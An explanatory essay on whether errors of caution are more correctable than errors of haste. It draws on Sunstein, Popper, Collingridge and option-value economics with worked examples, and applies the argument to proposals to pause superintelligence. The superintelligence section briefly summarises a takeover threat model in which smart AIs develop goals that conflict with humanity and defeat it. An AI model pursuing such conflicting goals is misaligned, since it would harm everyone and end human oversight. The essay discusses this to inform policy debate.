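# Are Errors of Excessive Caution Easier to Correct than Errors of Haste?

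## What is the argument, and what objection does it answer?

People deciding about a dangerous new technology can proceed before it is safe enough (an error of haste), or delay or forgo a technology that would have been safe enough and beneficial (an error of caution). Environmental lawyers have argued for decades over how to weigh the two errors, and more recently the same argument has been part of the debate on advanced AI. Much of the disagreement is about whether the two are equally hard to correct. The correctability asymmetry is the claim that errors of haste can destroy the ability to correct mistakes, while errors of caution leave it intact.

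### Precaution and the symmetry objection

The precautionary principle says, roughly, that regulators should act against a serious hazard before scientists have proved that it is real. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed that where damage might be serious or irreversible, a lack of full scientific certainty was no reason to put off cost-effective measures. The word "irreversible" is important because people can safely wait for proof, pay for the damage and tighten the rules afterwards only if they can repair the harm. Otherwise, the proof may come too late to be useful.

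The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2002), in *The Paralyzing Principle*, attacked a stronger version of the idea, in which any possible risk to health, safety or the environment calls for regulation, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. He argued that this rule gives no guidance because regulation also creates risks, which the rule forbids too.

Some of the risk comes from lost benefits. Long testing protects patients from bad drugs, but it also keeps good drugs from patients who need them. Some comes from substitutes, since a country that bans nuclear power will probably burn more coal. Regulation also costs money, which matters because poorer people tend to be less healthy. Sunstein reports that a stricter limit on arsenic in American drinking water would have cost over $200 million a year and might have saved as few as six lives annually. Low-end estimates are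 that every $7 million of regulatory spending leads to one death, so the limit might cause nearly 30 deaths. It might also push people off the public supply and onto private wells, which have more arsenic in them. Sunstein doesn't vouch for the $7 million figure, but the argument only needs it to be possible, because a principle that requires action against merely possible harms must count this one too.

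None of this applies to the Rio wording, and Sunstein calls the weak versions of the principle unobjectionable. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, Sunstein (2006) extended the objection to irreversibility by arguing that irreversible harms are sometimes on all sides of a problem and that regulation can itself cause them. The symmetry objection is the claim that irreversibility is therefore a reason against caution as well as for it, because delay and restriction also cause losses that nobody can undo. For example, the death of a patient waiting for a good drug to be approved is as irreversible as a death caused by a bad drug.

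Sunstein supports caution in some cases. In his 2006 article, he recommends buying an "option" to prevent a harm later when the harm is irreversible and regulators know little about its size or likelihood. He also recommends special precautions against catastrophes. His objection is to treating an irreversible loss on one side of a choice as enough to settle it.

### The reply in four premises

Defenders of caution can grant all of this and still deny that the two errors are on a par. Their reply has four premises.

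1. Excessive caution costs a bounded amount. There is a limit to the size of the loss, whether or not anyone can restore it. This depends on how much delay costs if all future generations count, and on whether deaths during a delay are an uncorrectable loss.
2. Excessive caution leaves the capacity to correct intact, meaning that people and institutions able to notice the mistake and change course still exist. This could be false if waiting can itself destroy that capacity. The historical test is whether people have noticed and undone past errors of caution.
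3. Haste may destroy the capacity to correct. How far this reaches depends on which errors of haste people can correct after all.
4. When people don't know which error they are about to make, they should prefer the one they can recover from. This needs an account of what makes an error correctable, and of when it is worth waiting to learn more.

The conclusion is that, in serious doubt, people should wait.

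The premises concern the people who would have to deal with a loss, rather than the loss itself. Every loss is irreversible in the thin sense that time runs one way, as Sunstein (2008) observed in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, using the example of a five-year delay to an oil project in Alaska. Nobody gets those five years of supply back, but the oil is still in the ground, and a government can issue the permit in the sixth year. After an existential catastrophe, which is human extinction or any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, nobody can decide to do better.

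The premise is that losses from excessive caution are bounded, not that they are recoverable. The distinction matters because patients who die waiting for a drug recover nothing when the regulator finally approves it. Someone who gives the reply can admit this and still hold that the number of such deaths has a ceiling, and that the regulator can move faster next time. The obvious objection is that a bounded loss can still be enormous.

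If any conceivable chance of ruin triggers the rule about preferring recoverable errors, the rule forbids nearly everything, probably including many precautions, and leads back to the paralysis Sunstein describes. One solution is to apply the rule only when the danger is reasonably plausible. (Sunstein allows even the strong precautionary principle such a threshold, though a low one.) Another is to stop expecting a rule to settle cases, and to treat losing the ability to correct errors as a very serious harm, which people still multiply by its probability and compare with the harms of waiting. The second seems easier to defend, but it makes the conclusion weaker than some advocates of caution would like.

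Sunstein thinks the precautionary principle looks workable partly because of loss aversion, the tendency to feel a worsening of the status quo more keenly than a gain one never received. A critic could say the same of the correctability asymmetry, since deaths from a new machine are easier to picture than deaths for want of a cure that nobody invented. That may well explain some of the argument's appeal, but it doesn't bear on whether the argument is right, because whether anyone would be left to fix a mistake is a question of fact.

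### Earlier versions: Jonas and the environmental writers

Hans Jonas, a German-born American philosopher, came close to the reply in *The Imperative of Responsibility*, which appeared in German in 1979 and in English in 1984. Jonas thought that the effects of modern technology exceed anyone's ability to predict them, so people would have to act on conflicting forecasts. He gave bad prognoses priority over good ones, writing that one should "give ear to those that warn catastrophe", a line Bertrand Guillaume (2019) quotes in *The Roots of Hans Jonas' Ethics of the Future, and Precaution*. The rule rested on a principle that appears in the Claremont Review of Books' *Technology Philosophy and Faith*, where Jonas forbids ever gambling with the existence or essence of humanity as a whole.

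That prohibition is an early source of the preference for recoverable errors, but the two treat uncertainty differently. Guillaume reads Jonas as believing that the uncertainty would never lift, and on that view it is hard to see what new finding would ever justify an end to waiting. Regulators who follow the precautionary principle take provisional measures and adjust them as the science improves. The correctability asymmetry is closer to the regulators' approach, since a large part of the case for waiting is that people will know more later.

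Jonas's rule doesn't answer Sunstein by itself either. Suppose one forecaster predicts a reactor disaster if a country builds nuclear plants, and another predicts ruinous warming if it doesn't. Listening to the bad prognosis doesn't help when there are two of them. The reply is to rank them by asking which disaster would leave people able to recover.

Environmental writers made roughly this argument against industry. In 2007 Rex Tillerson, then head of the oil company Exxon Mobil, warned that hasty climate regulation could hurt economic development, the fight against poverty and public health. The freelance writer Kurt Cobb called this an economic precautionary principle and answered it in *Why the precautionary principle doesn't cut both ways* (2007). Cobb argued that regulation might cause "a transient loss of wealth", while damage to the biosphere might kill a colossal number of people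 and destroy civilization itself, on which the economy depends. He stated the asymmetry plainly in *Ruin is forever*: "If you are dead, you cannot mount a comeback." The word "transient" is the weak point in his answer, because Tillerson was also talking about poverty and public health, and deaths from diseases of poverty are permanent.

During the BP oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, the Center for Progressive Reform made a different argument for precaution in *Wall Street Journal Editorial Revives the Sport of Precaution Bashing*, which named Sunstein as a leading critic. It argued that a walker who comes to a dark pool that might be quicksand should go around it if the detour poses no other deadly danger. In the Center's view, saving energy instead of drilling offshore was such a detour, with no appreciable risk. The Center granted that if the alternative to drilling were nuclear power,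 there would be risks on both sides to weigh. This claim is narrower than Cobb's. It denies that the risks are symmetrical when a safe alternative exists, but leaves Sunstein's hard cases, where there are risks on both sides, largely unresolved.

### The dispute over superintelligence

Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Misalignment means that an AI's goals conflict with what people want from it. A pause is a deliberate halt or slowdown in developing or deploying advanced AI that is meant to be temporary.

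The best-known case for stopping is Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that sufficiently smart AIs will develop goals that put them in conflict with humanity, that humanity would lose, and that governments should therefore impose a global ban. The premise that haste may destroy the ability to correct errors is central to their argument. In a supplement on the book's website, *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, they allow that rushing ahead and hoping for the best may be a great approach to most technologies, but say it fails here because "we get no second chances".

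They also say, on the same page, that they are not advocates of the precautionary principle and are not warning about a fringe risk to be on the safe side. They expect the current course to kill everyone, with high probability. Anyone who agrees with that forecast hardly needs the correctability asymmetry, since the odds alone favour stopping. The asymmetry matters more for people who put the danger at, say, one in ten and still think that is too high a risk to take with the whole species when waiting is possible.

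In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) applies the symmetry objection to AI. He writes that one could equally maintain that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". About 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes, and a superintelligence that worked as intended might cure most of what kills them. Since waiting isn't safe either, Bostrom rejects the comparison of AI development to Russian roulette and instead compares it to dangerous surgery for a patient with severe heart disease. The operation might kill the patient at once, but without it, a small daily risk of death adds up until the disease kills the patient.

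The comparison shows well the harm delay can do, but it leaves out whether anyone can correct the error afterward. When a patient dies in surgery, the surgeons are still there, and the next patient may benefit from what they learned. If a superintelligence killed everyone, nobody would be left to learn from the mistake or benefit from the lesson. How much that matters depends partly on whose interests count. In his paper, Bostrom deliberately takes a person-affecting view that considers only people who already exist, and each of them has one life to lose whether the cause is an AI or a failing heart. On an impersonal view, which also counts possible future people, losing everyone at once is a much larger loss than the same number of separate deaths.

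### "Later" and "never"

The two sides are closer than their slogans suggest, and much of their disagreement is about timing. Yudkowsky and Soares think humanity should build superintelligence someday. In Bostrom's analogy, the patient may sensibly postpone the operation if a better surgeon is likely to turn up, and the paper's model often favours a brief pause before full deployment.

The reply supports delaying the technology much more strongly than forgoing it. Suppose a safe superintelligence would bring some benefit every year. Waiting ten years would forfeit roughly ten years of benefit, while forgoing the technology would forfeit the benefit of every year in which people would have had it. The claim that the loss from caution is bounded is therefore plausible for a ten-year delay but much harder to believe for permanent renunciation, unless the technology could never have been safe,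 in which case renouncing it was not an error.

Public proposals fall at different points between delaying superintelligence and forgoing it. *AI 2040: Plan A*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, recommends that governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Luisa Rodriguez and Elizabeth Cox describe the extra decade as time for solving alignment, spreading the technology's power widely and "keeping the whole thing reversible", which applies the correctability asymmetry to policy. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Aaron Scher, David Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a halt that would last until development can go ahead without catastrophic risks, rather than until a set date as in Plan A. Anthony Aguirre (2023) comes closer to forgoing superintelligence in *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future*, which argues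 that humanity should choose not to develop superhuman general-purpose AI and should instead get AI's benefits from systems that people can understand and control.

Bostrom notes that Yudkowsky and Soares propose a treaty of unlimited duration and yet seem to favour building superintelligence after some presumably very long delay. In *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, they answer that it can't and shouldn't, and that the world will need an "off-ramp". The off-ramp they favour is using biotechnology to make future researchers so much more intelligent that they have a chance of getting superintelligence right on the first try. They call the choice between pursuing superintelligence at full speed and renouncing it permanently a false dichotomy.

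A conditional halt can become permanent if nobody ever meets the condition. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, the AI researcher Katja Grace (2022) counts halting work until there is strong confidence in its safety as a form of slowing down, and openly accepts that this might mean a permanent end to systems that are intrinsically unsafe. Conversely, a decision for "never", even one meant to be final, is in practice a delay of unknown length as long as later decision-makers can reopen the question. It becomes uncorrectable only through lock-in, when the restriction is practically impossible to change.

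All of that concerns humanity as a whole. Grace also mentions that some people want to hurry because people alive now could die just before an age of long and flourishing lives, even if reaching it a bit later is fine for posterity. A twenty-year pause may affect an eighty-year-old in much the same way as a permanent ban, since they may not live to see it end.

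## What makes an error correctable?

Sunstein's point about the delayed Alaskan oil applies to every choice, because any act is irreversible if described narrowly enough. If a government builds a highway in upstate New York in May, Sunstein writes, nothing else will happen on that land in May, even if the government replaces the highway later. Similarly, a couple who can easily divorce will still have been married in the meantime.

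Irreversibility is a poor test by itself because it applies both to building a reactor and to not building one. People first have to say what they want to be able to recover, which might be the earlier situation, the thing they lost, or the power to choose differently next time.

### Four ideas that people run together

The reply's premises already use two of the four ideas, a bounded loss and a surviving capacity to correct. The other two are a reversible act and a recoverable loss. An act is reversible if people can later stop or undo it without too great a burden. A loss is recoverable if someone can later restore what was lost or compensate those who bore the loss.

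An error can have some of these four properties without the others. Refusing a good drug is reversible but can cause an unrecoverable loss. A company can't undo a failed advertising campaign, but it may earn the money back. If a parliament can repeal a mistaken ban at any time, it can still correct the error, but the loss has no fixed limit because it grows for as long as the ban stands.

On a person-affecting view, human extinction is a bounded loss of about eight billion lives, even though it ends the capacity to correct errors. So a limit on the size of the loss can't by itself distinguish errors of caution from errors of haste.

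The risk writer Nassim Nicholas Taleb's concept of "ruin" comes close to the idea of a lost capacity to correct, but he defines it too broadly. In a passage quoted in *Criticising Taleb's Precautionary Principle Paper* (Conjectures and Refutations, 2019), he says that precaution is for preventing ruin, meaning outcomes with unrecoverable losses. Taken literally, that includes every death and every broken heirloom. His example of a gambler who has lost his entire fortune and can't return to the game is better than his definition. A gambler who has lost nine-tenths of his fortune may never win it back, but he can still play more carefully or stop. Taleb adds that even a ruined gambler can earn more money, whereas there is no such way back from a planetwide collapse.

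### Sunstein's three meanings of irreversibility

On the plainest reading, a change is irreversible when restoring the earlier state is impossible or extremely difficult on a relevant timescale. Sunstein treats this as a matter of degree. People can restore many lost forests, so the useful question is how much restoring them would cost. Permanence alone also doesn't justify much caution, since losing a wisdom tooth is permanent but hardly matters. American courts similarly require a harm to be serious as well as irreparable before they halt a project ahead of trial. On this reading, irreversibility only makes a harm worse, and a special principle for irreversible harms becomes a principle for large ones.

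To economists, an investment is irreversible when the investor can't get the cost back. A firm that buys office equipment will lose part of the price if it resells, while someone who puts money in a bank account can take it out again. An investor with sunk costs has also given up the chance to wait for better information, which is why keeping choices open can have an option value. This doesn't always favour precaution, because a power company that replaces its coal plants to cut emissions has sunk that capital too. Some observers concluded that uncertainty about the climate was therefore a reason to invest less in cutting emissions. Sunstein disagrees, because he thinks the likely losses from warming are large enough to justify the sunk costs.

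The third meaning comes from environmental ethics. Nothing can really replace an extinct species of tiger, and an artificial watercourse doesn't replace a wild river. Sunstein calls such goods incommensurable, meaning that people don't value them on the same scale as money. He adds that this doesn't make them infinitely valuable, since parents take some precautions to protect their children and decline others. Precautions can also destroy unique things. In *Irreversibility*, Sunstein (2010) extended the economic and ethical meanings to public health questions such as the overuse of antibiotics.

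A defender of caution who relies on any of these meanings cannot answer the symmetry objection. The death of a patient waiting for a cure is serious, nobody can recoup it, and it is about as unique as a loss can be. Sunstein's *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (2018) defines a loss as irreparable if nothing can restore the earlier situation, or restore it well enough, and the patient's death fits that definition too. All of these definitions describe what someone has lost. The economic one comes nearest to the correctability asymmetry because it also concerns what someone can still choose later.

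### Five conditions for correcting a mistake

A mistake can be corrected only if someone survives it and someone notices it. The means of correcting it must exist, with enough time left to use them, and someone must have the authority and the will to act.

The Austrian-born philosopher Karl Popper favoured piecemeal reform over "utopian engineering", the attempt to remodel a whole society according to a blueprint, partly because piecemeal reform makes errors easier to notice. In a passage quoted in Econlib's *Fine Tuning Policy*, he writes that the piecemeal reformer goes "step by step, carefully comparing the results expected with the results achieved". That comparison is much harder when a government changes everything at once, because nobody can tell which change caused what. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that wholesale plans also concentrate power, and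 because authoritarian governments are hostile to public criticism, the planners lose the feedback they need. Its example is Soviet collectivisation, which led to some 10 million deaths. Popper himself at first took the early Soviet experiments for piecemeal reform, partly because the world didn't yet know how bad they were.

Popper thought that who should rule mattered less than how to stop bad or incompetent rulers from doing too much damage. He valued democratic elections mainly because they let people remove a government without violence.

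David Collingridge, writing from the late 1970s, applied Popper's ideas to the social control of technology. His "dilemma of control" is that a technology is easy to change when it is new, but people don't yet know what harm it will do, and by the time they know, changing it is slow and expensive. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, retells his example of the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change the design and use of cars, but nobody could have predicted the problems with air pollution and leaded petrol. Those problems are now obvious, but so many other things depend on the car that it is hard to change. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, makes the related recommendation to consider separately what regulators can know and what they can control.

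Collingridge advised making decisions that are easy to correct. A decision is easy to correct if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, the mistake does little damage in the meantime, and they can repair the damage at little expense. This favours small units and low fixed costs. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling) describes his studies of technologies with the opposite features, such as nuclear power, large irrigation schemes and the American space shuttle, which all took a long time to build and tied up a lot of capital.

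Some mistakes are also hard to detect. Collingridge described a "hedging circle" in energy policy, in which planners forecast high demand to be on the safe side and build enough power stations to meet it. Consumers then use more because supply is plentiful, and the forecast looks correct. When one expert dominates a field, there may also be nobody in a position to notice a mistake. Genus and Stirling mention Kehoe, the leading authority on environmental lead in the 1930s, whose findings led to a mistaken limit for safe exposure.

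Even when people notice a mistake and could fix it, they may not want to. Stephen Breyer, then an appeals court judge, gave this as a reason to halt federal projects that had gone ahead without a proper environmental review. In Sunstein's account of the case, administrators are less likely to destroy a nearly finished project than one they have just started. A late review may therefore change nothing, even though the project could still physically be demolished.

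### The price of staying correctable

Collingridge admitted that flexibility is usually expensive. Croy objects that nobody can work out the price early enough for Collingridge's advice to be useful. In 1908 people could not have estimated the cost of monitoring pollution from cars, since they hadn't foreseen the pollution and had no means of measuring it. Mistakes are bound to happen, but they may be rare or trivial, and catching them takes money away from the goal. Croy thinks a less flexible path can be at least as reasonable when the goal is urgent, as in the search for a cure for AIDS. He also rejects the advice to keep as many options open as possible. Every decision closes some options and opens others, so what matters is how many desirable ones remain, and identifying them requires prediction.

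Croy is right that the argument needs forecasts. Anyone who prefers the correctable error needs some grounds for thinking that the other error is uncorrectable, and likely enough to justify risking the correctable one. But the forecast can be cruder than the one a car maker would have needed in 1908. People can worry about superintelligence in this way without predicting its particular side effects, as long as they have a reason to think that a mistake could leave nobody able to respond, and a rough idea of the odds.

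Croy proposes developing several alternatives at once and making sure that some of them are easy to correct. This seems sensible for educational software, his subject, because a program can fail in one school while other schools use something else. It doesn't help if the failure of one alternative would end all the others.

### Deutsch's case against precaution

In a line collected by the quotation site Quotewise, the physicist David Deutsch asks whether the imperative "not to destroy the means of correcting mistakes" might be the only moral imperative, from which all the others follow. In his Nautilus essay *Why It's Good To Be Wrong* (2013), he argues that because any source of knowledge can be wrong, people should stop looking for an authority that never errs and ask, as Popper did, how to detect and eliminate errors. Where mistakes can kill, he says, people should make them in theory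 or in the laboratory whenever possible, but he acknowledges that sometimes they can't, for example when the patient is already dying.

This looks like a foundation for the correctability asymmetry, but Deutsch attacks the precautionary principle, which he describes as avoiding everything not known to be safe. In his book *The Beginning of Infinity*, he calls it "blind pessimism". Alan Forrester, who writes Conjectures and Refutations, explains that the principle assumes existing knowledge is basically sound and the danger comes from new things. He argues that existing knowledge is also full of flaws, some of which might destroy civilisation. Nobody can set a limit on how bad those flaws are, because that would require being certain of making the right decision whenever the stakes were above the limit. In his view, the only protection is to get better at inventing and criticising ideas, so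 that people solve problems faster. Forrester applies this to genetic modification. The Black Death killed between 30 and 60 per cent of Europe's population without any genetic engineering, and people who know how to manipulate genes might be able to stop the next such plague.

In terms of the five conditions, the argument is that people need knowledge to correct errors, and if they slow its growth they will have less of it when they need it. This is a good objection to caution as a general policy. It also challenges the premise that excessive caution leaves the capacity to correct intact, at least if the caution went as far as permanent stagnation. The objection is weaker against delaying one technology while other research continues, though delaying AI is harder to separate from slowing other research, since AI can itself do research.

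The point about hidden flaws also applies to new technologies. If nobody can put an upper limit on the damage a mistaken belief might cause, that includes the mistaken belief that a superintelligence is safe. Solving problems faster helps only if people survive to solve them. So Deutsch's imperative doesn't settle whether to go ahead with a technology. People still have to work out whether going ahead or holding back is more likely to destroy the means of correcting mistakes, and the answer will differ from one technology to another.

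### Six cases

The table applies the conditions to six cases, assuming in each that the decision behind the outcome was a mistake. Model weights are the learned numbers that make an AI system work. Once a developer publishes them, anyone can download and run a copy.

| Case | Is the loss recoverable? | Does someone survive? | Will they notice? | Do the means exist? | Is there time? | Authority and will? |
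|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-year delay | Partly | Yes | Probably, if they look | Yes, end the delay | Yes, for those still alive | Usually |
| Death from a disease whose cure came late | No | Yes, but not the patient | Not always | Only for later patients | Only for later patients | Usually, for later patients |
| Lost species | No | Yes | Often too late | Only for other species | Only for other species | Varies by country |
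| Published model weights | Depends on the harm | Yes, barring a catastrophe | Usually, once harm appears | No recall, but perhaps defences | Depends how fast harm spreads | Split among many people |
| Worldwide ban | Partly | Yes, barring another catastrophe | Harder with no country outside it | Yes, if the skills survive | Probably | Doubtful |
| Human extinction | No | No | No | No | No | No |

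When a cure comes too late for some patients or a species dies out, the loss is as permanent for those who bear it as human extinction would be. But people can still do better for later patients and other species.

A developer who withholds a model's weights can publish them later, but one who has published them can't get the copies back. How far a mistaken release can still be corrected depends on what the model can do. If its worst use is writing spam, people can build better filters. If it would help someone make a pandemic pathogen, a defence might come too late for a great many people.

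A worldwide ban is the hardest case for defenders of caution, even though in principle governments need only agree to lift it. It removes the comparison that a national ban leaves in place, where people can see what they are missing by looking at other countries. The officials who enforce a worldwide ban may also be the only people able to end it, and they may have their own reasons to keep it. Popper's worry about planners who lose their critics applies to such a ban.

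Making such a ban easier to leave would make it easier to correct, but a ban that any government can leave whenever it likes probably won't hold. Sunstein points out that flexibility is sometimes undesirable, as it was for Ulysses, who had to give up his freedom of action to get past the Sirens. A ban that no government can leave might hold, but it could end in lock-in. Anyone designing a pause has to settle for something in between, and it isn't obvious where.

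Even so, a bad ban leaves people who might notice and repeal it, whereas extinction removes all five conditions together. A difference of this kind is enough to answer the symmetry objection, so Cobb did not need to call the losses from climate regulation "transient". Defenders of caution have to show that haste is more likely than caution to leave nobody able to change course, and by a wide enough margin to justify the harm that waiting does. Deaths during a delay are a reason to keep it short and, if there are enough of them, a reason not to delay at all. But to show that the two errors are equally correctable, a critic would have to argue that caution can also permanently remove one of the five conditions.

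## When is it worth waiting to learn more?

The last premise of the reply is that people who don't know which error they are about to make should prefer the one they can recover from. A theorem in economics supports this under certain conditions. It shows that a choice that lets people take an irreversible step later has extra value if better information is coming. The amount depends mostly on how much people will learn and what they lose by waiting.

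### Option value

An option is a right to do something later without having to do it. Sunstein gives the example of an investor who buys land containing gold that is currently too expensive to mine. The investor is paying for the chance to mine it if the cost falls.

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher applied this idea to conservation in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). They imagined a virgin redwood forest that the authorities could keep for recreation or open to clear-cut logging, without knowing what each choice was worth. If the authorities keep the forest and learn that it was worth little, they can still log it, but if they log it and learn that it was worth more standing, they can't act on what they learned. Arrow and Fisher concluded that the benefits expected from an irreversible decision "should be adjusted to reflect the loss of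 options it entails". The economist Claude Henry published the same result that year.

Fisher later listed three conditions for the result. People must be uncertain about future costs and benefits, they must have some chance of becoming less uncertain over time, and at least one choice must be irreversible. The extra value exists even for someone who isn't averse to risk and simply adds up gains and losses weighted by their probabilities.

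Ordinary cost-benefit analysis misses this value because it compares developing the forest now with preserving it forever. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, adds waiting as a third choice. Waiting is at least as good as committing to preserve the forest forever, since anyone who waits can still preserve it later. The case for developing now therefore has to be stronger than the usual analysis requires. But the chapter also states that there is nothing to gain by delay if nobody can resolve the ignorance.

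### A worked example

Suppose a government has to decide whether to launch a technology that has a 20 percent chance of being dangerous. Launching is worth 100 if the technology is safe and −300 if it is dangerous, while never launching is worth 0. The government can also wait one period and learn for certain whether the technology is safe. Waiting lowers the value of a safe launch by 10, because the benefits arrive late, but loses nothing if the technology is dangerous.

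Launching now is worth

0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 = 20.

An analyst who compares this only with never launching will recommend a launch, because 20 is more than 0. If the government waits, it launches the safe technology late and drops the dangerous one, so waiting is worth

0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 0 = 72.

Waiting avoids an expected loss of 60 from a dangerous launch (0.2 × 300) but loses an expected 8 because the benefits arrive late (0.8 × 10), which leaves the gap of 52. Economists have given the 60 and the 52 similar names, which causes confusion. Traeger (2014) explains that Arrow and Fisher's "quasi-option value" is the value of learning for someone who waits, which is 60 here. The "option value" in the literature on business investment is the net value of waiting, which is 52.

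The government can prefer waiting even when the chance of danger is well below 20 percent. If the probability of danger is p, waiting loses an expected 10 × (1 − p) and saves an expected 300 × p. Waiting is better when the odds of danger are higher than the loss from waiting divided by the loss from a dangerous launch. Here that ratio is 1 to 30, so waiting is better if the probability of danger is above about 3 percent. Someone who puts the danger from superintelligence at one in ten can therefore think that launching is better than never launching and still prefer to wait.

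If the technology is safe, a government that waits still gets the benefit later, so this comparison depends on the loss from the delay rather than the full benefit of 100. This holds only if the wait eventually ends.

### Withdrawal, permanent bans and slow learning

Now suppose that the government can withdraw a dangerous technology after launching it, at a loss of 30. Launching now is worth

0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 30 = 74,

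which is more than the 72 from waiting. A launch also teaches people whether the technology is dangerous, and now they survive the lesson and can act on it. Waiting would save an expected 6 and cost an expected 8, so it isn't worth it. In this version caution is the worse choice even though the technology is exactly as likely to be dangerous as before.

The margin is thin, though, because launching is better than waiting only if the average loss from a dangerous launch is below 40. If the withdrawal sometimes fails and the government suffers the full loss of 300, the withdrawal has to work more than 96 percent of the time. At 95 percent, launching is worth 71.3 and waiting is better again. A recall plan that is adequate for a faulty car may therefore be inadequate for a technology whose worst outcome would cause a far greater loss than a recall.

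The opposite problem is that a temporary pause might become permanent. In the example of the launch that nobody can withdraw, if q is the chance that waiting turns into a permanent ban worth 0, waiting is worth (1 − q) × 72. This is more than the 20 from launching as long as q is below 1 − 20/72, or about 72 percent.

That margin favors caution, but its size depends on how good the technology would be. If a safe launch were worth 1,000 and nothing else changed, launching now would be worth 740 and waiting 792. Waiting would then be better only if the chance of a permanent ban were below 7 percent. If the loss from a dangerous launch were also ten times larger, at 3,000, the limit would go back up to about 75 percent. So people who expect enormous benefits from AI and only moderate harm if it goes wrong have good reason to fear a permanent ban, much more than people who expect harm on the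 same scale as the benefits.

The example has also assumed that waiting always reveals the truth. Suppose instead that if the technology is dangerous, a period of research finds the danger only with probability r, and that the government launches if the research finds nothing. Some dangerous launches now get through, and waiting is worth

72 − 60 × (1 − r) = 12 + 60r.

This exceeds 20 only if r is above about 13 percent. At r = 0, the government pays for a delay and then launches knowing no more than it did at the start. If uncertainty about modern technology never lifts, as Hans Jonas seems to have believed, option value gives no reason to wait.

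The formula also shows why the theorem is true. Launching is worth 20 whatever r is, because a government that has launched has no decision left to improve. Waiting becomes more valuable as r rises, so the prospect of learning more can turn a decision to launch into a decision to wait, but not the reverse. Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, proved the general version for all-or-nothing choices in the same way.

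A high risk of a permanent ban is a stronger reason not to wait when learning is slow. The table gives the highest risk of a permanent ban at which waiting is still the better choice.

| Chance that waiting reveals an existing danger | Value of waiting if it is sure to end | Highest acceptable chance of a permanent ban |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 72 | 72% |
| 75% | 57 | 65% |
| 50% | 42 | 52% |
| 25% | 27 | 26% |
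| 13% | 20 | About 0% |

If research is slow, the government might want to wait more than once. Suppose each period of research has a 50 percent chance of finding a danger that earlier research missed, and each further period costs another 10 if the technology is safe. The first period cuts the expected loss from an undetected danger from 60 to 30, and the second cuts it to 15. A third would cut it to 7.5, saving 7.5 at an expected cost of 8. The government should therefore launch after two periods if it has found nothing, even though some risk remains. Option value, at least in this form, supports waiting only until further research would cost more than it saves.

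People can also use the time to make a technology safer, not just to find out whether it is safe. If one period of work turned every dangerous version into a safe one, waiting would be worth 90 instead of 72. Many advocates of an AI pause want the time mainly for this work. Their case then depends on whether safety research would progress during the pause, which is a separate question from whether tests would reveal a danger.

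Estimates of option value from real decisions are scarce and inconsistent. The OECD chapter reports that Bulte and colleagues (2002) found that uncertainty about the value of Costa Rica's tropical forests justified more conservation, but that this effect was much smaller than that of ordinary valuation questions, such as how to count benefits to the rest of the world. Corrigan and colleagues (2008) surveyed people about cleaner water in Clear Lake, Iowa, and found that they valued a further year of learning at more than 75 percent of what they would pay for the improvement. The survey had only 158 respondents, and it measured what people wanted, not what the information would have been worth to them. The Costa Rican result seems the more useful warning for AI, where disputes are also mostly about basic quantities that option value can't settle, above all the probability of disaster.

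### When the choice is a matter of degree

Launching in the example is all or nothing, but many real choices are about how much to do. A country can emit more or less carbon dioxide, and an AI company can train larger models sooner or later. For these choices, the theorem no longer guarantees that people who expect to learn more soon should do less in the meantime, though sometimes they should.

Epstein gives one case where the intuitive view, that expecting to learn more is a reason to hold back, is right. A planner can pave as much farmland as they like for highways, now or later, but can't turn a highway back into a farm. If the planner expects to know more before deciding again, they should pave less now. This holds because the benefits of each period add up, and paving now affects later benefits only by limiting how much farmland is left.

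In a second case, a household decides how much of its wealth to spend now and how much to save. Spending is irreversible too, since money already spent can't be saved. Next year the household will learn something about the return on its savings, which will help it divide its remaining money between that year and the one after. It therefore expects to be better off in the future. If it wants its spending to be fairly even over time, it will spend part of this expected gain now, and so save less than it would if it expected to learn less. Epstein found that learning could either raise or lower first-period spending.

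Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, asked whether something similar happens with pollution. In their model, society consumes a good that may turn out to be toxic. The damage depends on total consumption over two periods, minus the part of the first period's pollution that has decayed. Before the second period, scientists may learn how toxic the good is. They compare "learn then act" with "act then learn".

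The prospect of better information has two opposing effects on how much society consumes now. Better information lets society choose its later consumption more efficiently, so it expects to be richer and can consume more now. But later consumption will also react more strongly to what scientists find, which makes the future riskier and gives society a reason to consume less now. Which effect is stronger depends on people's risk aversion, which measures how much they dislike a gamble, and their prudence, which measures how much more they save when their future income becomes riskier. If v is the value people get from consumption, and primes mark derivatives, absolute risk aversion is −v″/v′ and absolute prudence is −v‴/v″. Gollier and colleagues found that better information reduces consumption now only if prudence is more than twice risk aversion. For some standard types of preference and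 risk, this condition is also sufficient.

In the common case where people are equally averse to a given percentage gamble whether they are rich or poor, expected scientific progress favours precaution in this model only if relative risk aversion is below 1. Relative risk aversion measures how fast extra consumption loses value as people get richer. At exactly 1, doubling someone's consumption halves the value of a further unit. Published estimates range from 0.1 to 100, and explaining one well-known puzzle about share prices would require a value of about 30, so the estimates don't settle whether the condition is met.

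Gollier and Treich model irreversibility as a rule that nobody can take the poison back out, so consumption in the second period can't fall below zero. This gives society another reason to consume less now. In a simulation with relative risk aversion of 0.5, going from no information to the best information they considered cut early consumption from 10 to 4 without the rule and to less than 2 with it. With relative risk aversion of 2, the two effects worked against each other, and more information sometimes raised early consumption even though the poison was irreversible. They conclude that the advice to preserve flexibility has "a weak economic basis".

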